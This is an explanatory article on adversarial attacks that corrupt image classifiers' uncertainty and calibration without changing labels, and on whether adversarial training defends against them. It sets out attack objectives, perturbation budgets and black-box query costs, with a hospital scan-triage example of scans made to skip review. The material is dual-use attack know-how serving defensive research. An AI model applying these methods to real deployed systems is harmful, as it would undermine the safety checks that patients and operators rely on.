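# Do adversarially robust uncertainty estimates transfer from image classifiers to generative models, foundation models, driving and medicine?

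## What does it mean to attack a model's uncertainty, and to ask whether a defence transfers?

Many machine-learning models produce an uncertainty estimate with each answer, which is a number for how likely the answer is to be wrong. People and software use this number to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network answer wrongly. The best-established defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs changed in this way. A smaller literature, dating from 2021, studies input changes that corrupt the uncertainty estimate and may not change the answer. There is evidence that adversarial training also limits this damage in image classification. It is an open question whether it does so for other kinds of model, and in uses such as driving and medicine.

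Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to label each scan as benign lesion, malignant lesion or no lesion, and sends any scan with an uncertainty above 0.6 to a radiologist. The model correctly labels one scan benign with an uncertainty of 0.52. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. The label stays the same, but the uncertainty rises to 1.09, so a radiologist reviews the scan unnecessarily. Another scan is hard to read. The model correctly labels it benign with an uncertainty of 0.97, high enough to send it to a radiologist. A similar attack lowers the uncertainty to 0.06, so no radiologist reviews it. Because both labels stay correct, checking the model's accuracy would not reveal either attack.

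*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital where a doctor uses a model's uncertainty to decide which computer-drawn tumour outlines need a closer look, and an attacker inflates that uncertainty to create needless work. *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* (Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues, 2026) adds unnecessary interventions and delayed diagnoses to the possible harms.

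### The numbers attached to an answer

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), summing over all classes k

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the first scan gets scores of 3 for benign, 1 for malignant and 0 for no lesion, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the confidence is 0.84.

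Predictive entropy takes in the whole set of probabilities and measures how evenly the model spreads them:

H = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable, which for three classes gives ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The first scan's entropy is 0.52. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 would still put "benign" on top, but with an entropy of 1.09. So would probabilities of 0.990, 0.007 and 0.003, with an entropy of 0.06. The label fixes only which probability is the largest, so an attacker has a lot of room to change the entropy without changing the label.

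Uncertainty can be aleatoric, which comes from ambiguity in the data itself, or epistemic, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. The standard introduction to both is Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019). *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a handwritten "5" that could as well be an "S", and epistemic uncertainty with a person who must judge from its looks whether a mushroom is poisonous. Learning about mushrooms would reduce that person's uncertainty, but no amount of study would resolve the ambiguity of the "5". Usage varies between fields. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares physicists' vocabulary with that of machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually tie epistemic uncertainty to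 the model's parameters, which more training data would determine more precisely.

Measuring the epistemic part requires several predictions for the same input, for instance from several networks trained separately. The usual measure is their variance, the mean of p² minus the square of the mean of p. Suppose two networks both give a lesion a 0.5 chance of being malignant. Both predictions indicate an ambiguous case, and their variance is zero. If one network gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5 but the variance is 0.16. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.69 in both situations, so entropy alone cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. A single fixed network provides no variance, and by convention its entropy is treated as aleatoric uncertainty. Nearly all research on uncertainty attacks has used single networks.

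Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Among scans labelled with a confidence of 0.9, a calibrated model gets nine in ten right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the inputs into buckets by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each bucket by its share of the inputs:

ECE = Σ (n(s)/N) · |accuracy(s) − confidence(s)|, summing over all buckets s

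If a model gives 60 of 100 scans a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right, and gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 20 right, the first bucket has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.2. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A more accurate model can be worse calibrated even without an attacker. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks of that time made fewer errors than older ones but were worse calibrated. An attacker can widen the gap. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) lowered the confidence of a network that classified small photographs with 88 per cent accuracy, which raised its ECE from 0.052 to 0.213 without changing its accuracy.

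The hospital's rule is an example of selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and passes the remaining cases to a person or a fallback. Two measures of how well such a rule works are coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. Suppose the model would mislabel 12 of 100 scans if it answered them all, but the threshold lets through only 80, of which it mislabels 4. Coverage is then 0.80 and selective risk is 4/80, or 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent without the threshold. A designer can fix the tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains.

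Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much a model can reduce its error rate by declining to answer some inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9 per cent probability that the model's five likeliest guesses would miss the true class in at most 2 per cent of the cases it answered. Its coverage was almost 60 per cent. Such a guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to set the threshold, so it does not apply to inputs that an attacker has altered.

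### Perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an input x to make a model fail. A budget ε limits its size, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For images, the limit usually applies to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, no colour value on the 0 to 255 scale may change by more than 8. Such a change is hard to notice, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of these values, and the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower each one, so the small effects on the model's output add up.

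The most common way to find δ is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes how each pixel value affects the quantity to be changed, moves all the values a small step in the direction that produces the desired change, trims anything over the budget, and repeats. This requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, but recent methods succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. The attacker may also craft the perturbation on a substitute model and then use it on the real target. Security researchers call this the transferability of attacks. It is different from the transfer of a finding, which means that a result shown in one setting also holds in another.

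Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. For parameters θ, inputs x with correct labels y, and a loss L that grows as the model does worse on the correct label, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Training alternates between two steps. The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that perturbed input. NIST counts the method among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, though it requires more computation during training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

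The formula has no term for the quality of the uncertainty estimate, so any protection adversarial training gives the estimate is a by-product. There is some reason to expect more protection against attacks that lower confidence than against attacks that raise it. The usual loss is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the correct class. Lowering the first scan's confidence from 0.84 to 0.40 raises this loss from 0.17 to 0.92 without changing the label. The inner search looks for high loss, so it favours perturbations like this one. Raising the confidence to 0.99 lowers the loss to 0.01, so the search will pass over perturbations that do this.

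### Three targets for one attacker

Most of the literature studies attacks on a model's answer. An uncertainty attack targets the uncertainty estimate U instead, whether or not the answer changes. It works within the same budget and often uses the same search method.

| Attack | What the attacker looks for within the budget | Effect on the hospital's rule |
|---|---|---|
| On the answer | a δ that changes the predicted class | a wrong label |
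| Over-confidence | the δ that makes U(x + δ) smallest | doubtful scans skip review |
| Under-confidence | the δ that makes U(x + δ) largest | clear scans go to review |

A successful attack is harder to define for the uncertainty estimate than for the answer, because a scan has a correct label but no correct uncertainty. The 2023 paper by Ledda and colleagues therefore defines the damage statistically. A good estimate is high where the model tends to be wrong and low where it tends to be right, and the attacker tries to break that link. A single altered scan, like either of the two at the start, is a sign of the damage, which shows up over many scans.

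In the example with 100 scans, an over-confidence attack on the 20 that would have gone to review causes them all to be accepted without it. The selective risk rises from 5 to 12 per cent, although no predicted label changes. The same paper classes this as a threat to integrity that is most serious for wrong predictions and for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data and should receive high uncertainty. NIST defines an integrity violation by the predictions the attacker obtains, whereas this attack leaves the predictions unchanged and corrupts the decision to accept them.

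An under-confidence attack threatens availability, which is timely and reliable access to the service. If it hits 50 of the 80 scans that the model would have answered, the radiologist must read 70 scans instead of 20. The attack can also raise the selective risk, which is the error rate among the scans still accepted. An attacker who knew which of the model's labels were right could target 50 correct ones, leaving 4 errors in the 30 accepted scans, a selective risk of 13 per cent. Without that knowledge, an attacker who hit 50 scans at random would leave the risk near 5 per cent, and the harm would be mostly extra workload.

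Review queues of this sort also exist outside hospitals, and some of the cases in them come from attackers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing web page detector that passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Of 4,600 such cases, the researchers identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal perturbation. They were presumably trying to get past the detector, not to flood the analysts, so the study is weak evidence that anyone attacks uncertainty on purpose. But it does show that a deployed system can rely on its uncertainty estimate while receiving hostile inputs.

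### Where the question of transfer comes from

The idea of transferring the defence comes from the closing lines of the paper on adversarial training by Ledda and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2024 and published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2026. They examined 23 adversarially trained image classifiers and concluded that users could rely on existing robust models instead of building a separate defence for uncertainty. They then pointed to "promising directions for transferring these findings to emerging areas in AI", naming generative models, which produce text or images, and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. They also named two safety-critical domains, autonomous driving and healthcare.

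This was a suggestion for future research, and the places on the list differ in kind. Driving and healthcare are uses. A car or a clinic may run much the same sort of image model as the original experiments did, in which case the mathematics stays put while the attacker's means and the cost of a mistake change: an attacker on the road may have to work with stickers on a sign. Generative models change more. Text comes in discrete words, so a bound on pixel values has no direct counterpart, and a language model may state its confidence in a sentence. "Does it transfer?" thus bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately:

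1. Uncertainty attacks work in the new setting: a small change to the input moves the estimate.
2. Adversarial training protects there: under the same attack and budget, the estimate moves less than in a comparable model with ordinary training.
3. The same explanation holds.
4. The protection is enough for the decisions that rely on the estimate.

An attack that works in a new setting doesn't show whether the defence works there, and the defence may work for different reasons than it did originally. Ledda and colleagues propose that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates by making a classifier less confident in general and making the boundary between classes, where entropy peaks, harder to reach. Their proof covers two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, and they present it as a guide for research, not a final theory. If this explanation fails for language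 models, for example, then a protective effect in one language model gives little reason to expect it in another.

Whether the protection is enough depends on the threshold and on how harmful a mistake would be. If an attacker could move an undefended model's entropy on the hospital's first scan anywhere between 0.06 and 1.09, and adversarial training narrowed this to between 0.40 and 0.70, the range, or uncertainty span, would shrink by about 70 per cent. But the hospital's threshold of 0.6 lies inside the narrower range, so the attacker could still decide whether a radiologist sees the scan. Even for image classifiers, it is still an open question whether the protection is enough, because Martínez-Martínez and colleagues report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to under-confidence attacks.

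## How can an image classifier's confidence be corrupted while its answers stay the same?

Researchers first studied uncertainty estimates under attack because they hoped to use them to detect attacks. An image altered to fool a network should end up in a region where the network has seen little training data, so its uncertainty there should be high. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) tested this on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Attacking an image usually raised the network's uncertainty, and changed it far more than adding random noise did.

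Their estimate came from Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout). Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, and MC-dropout continues this after training. The network processes the same image many times, each time with different units switched off, and the variance of its predictions is the uncertainty estimate. The detector rejects any image whose variance exceeds a threshold. Feinman and colleagues also used a second test, which looks for images far from the training data of a class, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. Ledda and colleagues (2023) report that the variance test caught 96 per cent of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

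Within the year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten detectors from seven papers, including the dropout detector, using attacks whose objectives took each detector into account. Against the dropout detector, they pushed the average of the random predictions towards the most likely wrong class until the predictions agreed on it, which brought the variance back under the threshold. The attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but it needed a notably large perturbation. Ledda and colleagues explain that this is because the image has to cross the boundary between classes to reach the wrong one, so the variance rises before it falls. An attacker who doesn't need a wrong label can avoid crossing that boundary.

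### How confidence moves under a fixed label

Suppose a classifier gives a scan raw scores of 3.0 for benign, 0.2 for malignant and 0 for no lesion, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.900, 0.055 and 0.045. An attacker then perturbs the scan so that the first score drops to 0.4 and the other two stay the same. The probabilities become 0.402, 0.329 and 0.269. The label is still "benign", but the confidence has dropped from 0.9 to 0.4 and the entropy has risen from 0.39 to 1.09, well past the hospital's review threshold of 0.6. The label would change only if the first score fell below 0.2, at which point the confidence would be about 0.35.

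An attacker can lower a raw score by 2.6 without visibly changing the image, because the small effects of changing some 150,000 colour values add up. Researchers usually scale these values from 0 to 1. If the attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.005, and the network responds roughly linearly over so small a range, an average effect of 0.0035 on the score per unit change in each value is enough to lower it by about 2.6, since 150,000 × 0.005 × 0.0035 ≈ 2.6.

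### Turning the ranking upside down

The damage is greatest when the attacker lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack on this principle. For a confidence score κ, such as the softmax confidence, the attacker computes how each pixel value affects κ for the predicted class and takes one step:

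x̃ = x − ε · sign(∇κ) if the prediction is right

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇κ) if the prediction is wrong

The attacker then checks the label. If it has changed, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times, and leaves the image unchanged if every attempt changes the label. In the white-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on the target model. In the black-box version, the attacker computes it on a substitute, a group of ten ResNet50 networks, and needs only the target's labels.

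They tested the attack on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured the selective risk at every possible coverage. The average over all coverages measures the quality of the uncertainty estimate, and lower is better. Besides softmax confidence and MC-dropout, they attacked deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output that learns which inputs to reject.

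| Estimate and network | Attacker | ε | Mean selective risk, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | white-box | 0.005 | 6.9% → 55.3% | 77.7% → 77.7% |
| Softmax, EfficientNetB0 | black-box | 0.05 | 6.9% → 30.1% | 77.7% → 77.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | white-box | 0.005 | 6.4% → 52.3% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet50s | black-box, substitutes of other designs | 0.05 | 6.4% → 29.1% | 77.6% → 77.6% |
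| MC-dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 passes | white-box | 0.005 | 9.5% → 62.3% | 71.7% → 71.9% |
| MC-dropout, MobileNetV2, 30 passes | black-box | 0.05 | 9.5% → 27.5% | 71.8% → 71.8% |
| SelectiveNet, VGG16, on CIFAR-10 | white-box | 0.005 | 0.7% → 12.2% | 93.5% → 93.5% |

EfficientNetB0 mislabels 22.3 per cent of the images, so a confidence estimate that ranked its predictions at random would have a mean selective risk of 22.3 per cent. The worst possible estimate, which ranks every wrong answer above every right one, has a mean selective risk of e + e · ln(1/e) for an error rate e, or 55.8 per cent here. The white-box attack reached 55.3 per cent, so it reversed the ranking almost completely. If a user accepted only the 20 per cent of predictions with the highest confidence, almost all of them would be wrong.

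SelectiveNet did no better. Before the attack, the VGG16 version accepted 77.8 per cent of the images and mislabelled 0.67 per cent of those. The attack raised this error rate to 8.29 per cent, with the same share of images accepted. The network mislabels 6.46 per cent of all images. If it accepted every one of those, the error rate would be 6.46/0.778 = 8.30 per cent, so under attack it accepted practically all of them.

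Larger ensembles resisted the attack better, but only when the perturbations were very small. Under the white-box attack at ε = 0.0005, mean selective risk was 26.9 per cent for a single ResNet50, 15.5 per cent for an ensemble of five and 13.4 per cent for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, it was 55.5 per cent for the single network and 51.1 per cent for the ensemble of ten. With MC-dropout, measuring uncertainty by entropy or by variance made little difference. The attack also works on epistemic uncertainty, since it raised MobileNetV2's mean selective risk from 12.0 to 62.4 per cent when variance was the estimate. At this budget, attacking the plain softmax score with dropout off did more harm than attacking the entropy or variance directly.

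The attack has two practical limits. First, the attacker must know which predictions are right, which requires the true labels or a good substitute. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that some attackers could do without them. For instance, someone who wants to ruin a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" and lower that of every "reject". Second, the smallest perturbations would disappear when the attacker saved the image. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255, and ε = 0.0005 is about an eighth of a step on that scale. At that budget, the attacker needs to change the pixel values after the software has read the file. An ε of 0.005 is a little over one step and would survive saving.

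In the published version of their paper, Galil and El-Yaniv credit earlier work with a similar attack on one family of models, which output a distribution over class probabilities. Their contribution was to show that common uncertainty estimates fail in the same way.

### Making several predictions agree

MC-dropout and deep ensembles both treat disagreement between predictions as a sign of ignorance, so an attacker can aim at the disagreement directly. In their minimum-variance attack, Ledda and colleagues search for the perturbation that makes S predictions p₁ … p_S for the same image as similar as possible:

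minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: (1/S) Σ ‖p_s(x + δ)‖² − ‖p̄(x + δ)‖²

Here p̄ is the average prediction. Their stabilizing attack takes the class c that the average already favours and pushes its probability up:

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: −ln p̄_c(x + δ)

Suppose two networks give a lesion a 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of being malignant. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09. Two kinds of attack can hide this disagreement without using the true label. A minimum-variance attack can succeed by moving both predictions to 0.6. This reduces the variance to zero but leaves the entropy at 0.67, so a rule based on entropy would still flag the scan. A stabilizing attack that moves both to 0.99 also removes the variance, and it lowers the entropy to 0.06.

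The experiments ran white-box over-confidence attacks on three sizes of ResNet using CIFAR-10, with 150 steps and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The stabilizing attack reduced both variance and entropy more than the minimum-variance attack or a Carlini-Wagner-type attack did. Neither of the two new attacks reduced accuracy.

The five-member deep ensembles were the least robust. They started from about the same uncertainty as networks trained with dropout, but at 8/255 every attack reduced their variance to the order of 10⁻⁶, whereas the dropout networks stayed around 10⁻⁴. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, but the two studies made different comparisons. Galil and El-Yaniv took one step with a far smaller budget, compared ensembles with a single network's softmax confidence and measured the ranking of images. Ledda and colleagues took many steps, compared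 ensembles with dropout and measured how far the uncertainty estimate fell. Ensembles may have done worse than dropout because a white-box attacker can optimise against their exact five members. With dropout, the attacker optimises against 30 random versions of the network, and the defender then measures uncertainty on 100 new ones. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles, which need more computation, to be more robust, but did not test this.

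They also attacked segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, and could lower the uncertainty there too.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

A classifier has no correct label for an out-of-distribution input, such as a photograph of a house number given to a model trained only on animals and vehicles. The uncertainty estimate is then the only safeguard. This makes an attack easier, because the attacker can raise the model's confidence in the label it already predicts.

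Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, did this with full knowledge of the model. At each of ten steps they took the model's current prediction ŷ and reduced the loss for it:

minimise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ), ŷ)

This reverses adversarial training's inner search and uses the model's own guess in place of the correct label. One experiment gave letters to models trained on handwritten digits, and the other gave photographed digits to models trained on CIFAR-10. The models were supposed to reject any image if their confidence was below 0.9.

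Some of the attacked methods were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) represents each class by a centroid, a central point in the space of features that the network computes from an image. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as the uncertainty, which takes one pass through the network. Two other methods, DUE and SNGP, feed the features into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides an uncertainty with each prediction.

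None of them withstood the attack on both tasks. SNGP rejected 90 per cent of the photographed digits before the attack and 2 per cent after it, at ε = 0.016, or about 4/255. DUE rejected 69 per cent of the letters before and 1 per cent after, at ε = 0.1, but its rejection rate on the photographed digits fell only from 95 to 81 per cent. DUQ's rejection rate on the photographed digits depended heavily on the attack budget, falling from 100 per cent before the attack to 72 per cent at ε = 0.016 and 4 per cent at ε = 0.063. A method that looks robust on one pair of datasets or at one budget may therefore fail on another.

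The figures for deep ensembles are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues used a single-step attack on them. The ensemble rejected only 44 per cent of the letters before the attack and 26 per cent after it. On the photographed digits, it rejected more images than before under larger attack budgets, probably because the attack overshot and not because the uncertainty estimate was sound.

Ledda and colleagues tested a case closer to everyday use, in which familiar and unfamiliar images arrive together. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, and had models trained on CIFAR-10 reject the most uncertain images first. Without an attack, the models mostly rejected the unfamiliar images. As the perturbation of those images grew, the models began to reject familiar images first. A hospital with such a system would send radiologists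 the scans it can handle and accept the ones it cannot. MC-dropout resisted the attack best, particularly when the network had also used dropout in training.

DUQ's uncertainty deteriorated there even under small perturbations, though larger ones did not ruin it completely. The paper suggests this is because a foreign image is hard to move close to a centroid. But its attack on DUQ took only ten steps of 0.001 each, which can shift a pixel value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255, so the larger budgets may have gone unused. Zeng and colleagues' result at ε = 0.063 suggests that a more thorough attack would have done more damage.

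### Four attacks on calibration

An attacker can also target the confidence value itself rather than the ranking. *Calibration Attacks* defines four such attacks, all of which must preserve the predicted class k. The table shows the ECE of ResNet-50 networks under the black-box versions. Before the attacks, their ECE was 0.052 on CIFAR-100 and 0.019 on a set of German traffic signs.

| Attack | What the attacker does | ECE, CIFAR-100 | ECE, traffic signs |
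|---|---|---|---|
| Under-confidence | minimises p(k) minus the largest other probability | 0.540 | 0.396 |
| Over-confidence | minimises 1 − p(k) | 0.124 | 0.029 |
| Maximum miscalibration | uses the first attack on right answers and the second on wrong ones | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Random confidence | moves p(k) towards a random target | 0.558 | 0.399 |

The black-box attacker tries changes, reads the probabilities after each one, and keeps those that help without changing the label. The attack took about 70 queries per image on average for CIFAR-100, and about 16 for the over-confidence version. It requires the system to return its probabilities, which Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack does not.

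Maximum miscalibration follows the same principle as their attack. With K classes and an accuracy of q, a perfect attack would give every right answer a confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer a confidence of 1. The ECE would then be q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K, which is 0.99 for the CIFAR-100 network. The actual attack reached only 0.606, partly because Obadinma, Zhu and Guo limited the number of iterations.

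The low ECE figures for the over-confidence attack are misleading. The attack raised average confidence on CIFAR-100 to 0.996. ECE stays small because the network is right on 88 per cent of images, but the 12 per cent it gets wrong now have near-certain confidence too. A rule that sends low-confidence images for review would miss nearly all of these errors, so selective risk is a better measure of the attack's harm than ECE.

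*Calibration Attacks* also found that lowering confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. Starting from images with a confidence near 0.9, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 takes about three times as large a change in the raw scores as moving from 0.9 to 0.8. That may explain part of the gap but not all of it, because the averages for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, were 20 and 884.

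These attacks can also be harder to detect than ordinary ones. Three existing detectors were scored on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, one detector scored 100 against a standard black-box attack, 71 against the under-confidence version and 52 against the over-confidence version. On traffic signs, however, the same detector scored 95 or more against all the white-box calibration attacks tested.

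*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later under-confidence attack that replaces the condition on the label with a second term in the loss. The attack minimises the loss for the correct label plus λ times the loss for an even spread of probability over all K classes. At the minimum, the correct class has a probability of (1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ). With ten classes and λ = 5 this is 0.25, compared with 0.083 for each of the others, so the network still chooses the correct label but with low confidence. In one example, a network recognised a Samoyed dog with a confidence of 40.1 per cent before the attack and 2.3 per cent after it. Perturbations made for one network had almost no such effect on two others. The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, so it is more useful for its idea than for its evidence.

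### The first defences

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ordinary adversarial training as a defence on one network, EfficientNetB0. They reported no significant gain, but their results varied with the perturbation size, ε. At ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack raised mean selective risk to 14.5 per cent with adversarial training and 29.2 per cent without it. At ε = 0.005, the risks were similar, at 57.0 and 55.3 per cent. Galil and El-Yaniv supposed that adversarial training concentrates on perturbations large enough to change the label, and that training on their own attack might work better.

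Obadinma, Zhu and Guo tested two defences designed for calibration attacks. Calibration attack adversarial training trains the network only on under-confident and over-confident examples whose label has not changed. Compression scaling leaves the network as it is and maps low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range. The table shows the ECE of ResNet-50 after the maximum miscalibration attack.

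| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 |
| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 |

Training on the uncertainty attack itself helped less than ordinary adversarial training on all three datasets, which counts against Galil and El-Yaniv's supposition. But it lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-100, from 88 per cent to 84 per cent, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 79 per cent.

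Compression scaling looks best in the table, but it may correct only the calibration error. The attack leaves most right answers with low confidence, so raising all low scores brings the average confidence closer to the accuracy. If the mapping keeps the scores in their original order, as its formula suggests, the wrong answers still have the highest confidence. A hospital that accepts the 80 per cent of scans with the highest confidence would then accept the same scans as it would without the defence, with the same errors, so the selective risk would not improve.

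The three most stable networks in the comparison came from a public ranking of adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised the ECE of one of them only from 0.190 to 0.209. But this network was badly calibrated before the attack, and it classified only 62 per cent of the images correctly. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo therefore judged such models unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration.

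## Does adversarial training also protect uncertainty estimates, and why?

The networks that best withstood the calibration attacks came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks attack-resistant image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images a model still labels correctly under attack. Ledda and colleagues measured how far an attacker could move the entropy of 23 models from this leaderboard, and gave a mathematical argument for why adversarial training should limit that movement. Their experiments do show limits on the entropy an attacker can reach, but this seems to be partly because some models are unsure about almost everything.

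### One range for every attack

Uncertainty attacks have different goals, and a model that resists one may not resist another. Ledda and colleagues therefore measure the whole range of entropy that an attacker can reach for one input within the budget. They call the size of this range the uncertainty span:

span(x) = max H(f(x + δ)) − min H(f(x + δ)), both over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An under-confidence attack looks for the perturbation that maximizes entropy, and an over-confidence attack looks for the one that minimizes it. (The preprint swapped the two formulas, and the published version corrects them.) Entropy changes continuously with the perturbation, so the attacker can also reach every value between the minimum and maximum. An attack that assigns random confidence picks a value within this range, and one that disguises unfamiliar images minimizes their entropy. A maximum miscalibration attack maximizes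 entropy when the model's answer is right and minimizes it when the answer is wrong.

Suppose an attacker can move the entropy of a correctly labelled scan between 0.2 and 0.5, and that of a wrongly labelled one between 0.8 and 1.2. The wrongly labelled scan will have the higher entropy whatever the attacker does. If the ranges widen to 0.2–0.9 and 0.6–1.2, they overlap, and the attacker can give the correctly labelled scan the higher entropy.

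The mean uncertainty span is the average of the spans over a dataset. Ledda and colleagues also report the mean of the squared spans, which gives more weight to images with very large spans. It equals the square of the mean span plus the variance of the spans.

Nobody can compute the two ends exactly for a large network, so the experiments estimate them with projected gradient descent. The stabilizing attack from the last section supplies the lower end. For the upper end, with K classes, it minimises

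−(1/K) Σ ln p(k), summing over all classes k

This loss is lowest when all classes are equally probable, which is also where entropy is highest. If the attacker cannot reach that point, the prediction with the lowest loss may not have the highest entropy. For example, probabilities of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 give a loss of 1.61 and an entropy of 0.64, while 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give a higher loss, 2.00, but also a higher entropy, 0.74. The search would choose the first set, so the true span may be larger than the measured one. However, the search may change the label while raising entropy, so an attacker who must keep the label might not reach the whole measured range.

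### The argument for two classes

The theory starts from an ambiguous image x. In unlimited data, a share z of the copies of x has the label A and the rest have the label B. The model gives A a probability of α. Its average loss on these copies under ordinary training is

−z · ln α − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives α = z, so ordinary training with enough data ends in perfect calibration.

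Adversarial training adds an attacker who can move the probability by up to β. If the label is A, the attacker lowers A's probability to α − β. If it is B, the attacker lowers B's probability to 1 − α − β. The loss becomes

−z · ln(α − β) − (1 − z) · ln(1 − α − β)

Its derivative is zero when z/(α − β) = (1 − z)/(1 − α − β), which gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The extra term pulls α towards 0.5, whichever class is more likely. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the model settles at α = 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.82 instead of 0.9, and its entropy on the clean image rises from 0.33 to 0.47. More generally, by the paper's theorem, an adversarially trained classifier has at least as much entropy on clean data as an ordinary one.

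Ledda and colleagues conclude that a robust model should narrow the range of entropy an attacker can reach from both ends. With two classes, entropy peaks exactly where the label changes, so a model that prevents label changes also keeps the attacker away from the peak, which should lower the top of the range. A robust model also starts with higher entropy, so an attacker has further to go to reach a given low value, which should raise the bottom.

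### Where the argument runs out

The theorem covers only clean images, so it does not directly imply a smaller span. The example can supply the missing step for two classes. If β is 0.1 for both models, an attacker can move the ordinary model's probability between 0.8 and 1.0, which gives an entropy span of 0.50. The adversarially trained model's probability moves between 0.72 and 0.92, which gives a span of 0.31. Using the same β favors the ordinary model, because an attacker can usually move an undefended network's probability by much more than 0.1.

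However, the derivation takes β as given and does not show that adversarial training makes it small. It also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, where fixing one weakness would only open another. Finally, it applies only to ambiguous images. If every copy of an image has the label A, then z = 1 and the loss reduces to −ln(α − β). For a fixed β, this loss keeps falling until α = 1, so it does not push the model towards 0.5. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are not ambiguous to a person, so this argument alone can hardly explain why a model would be unsure about them.

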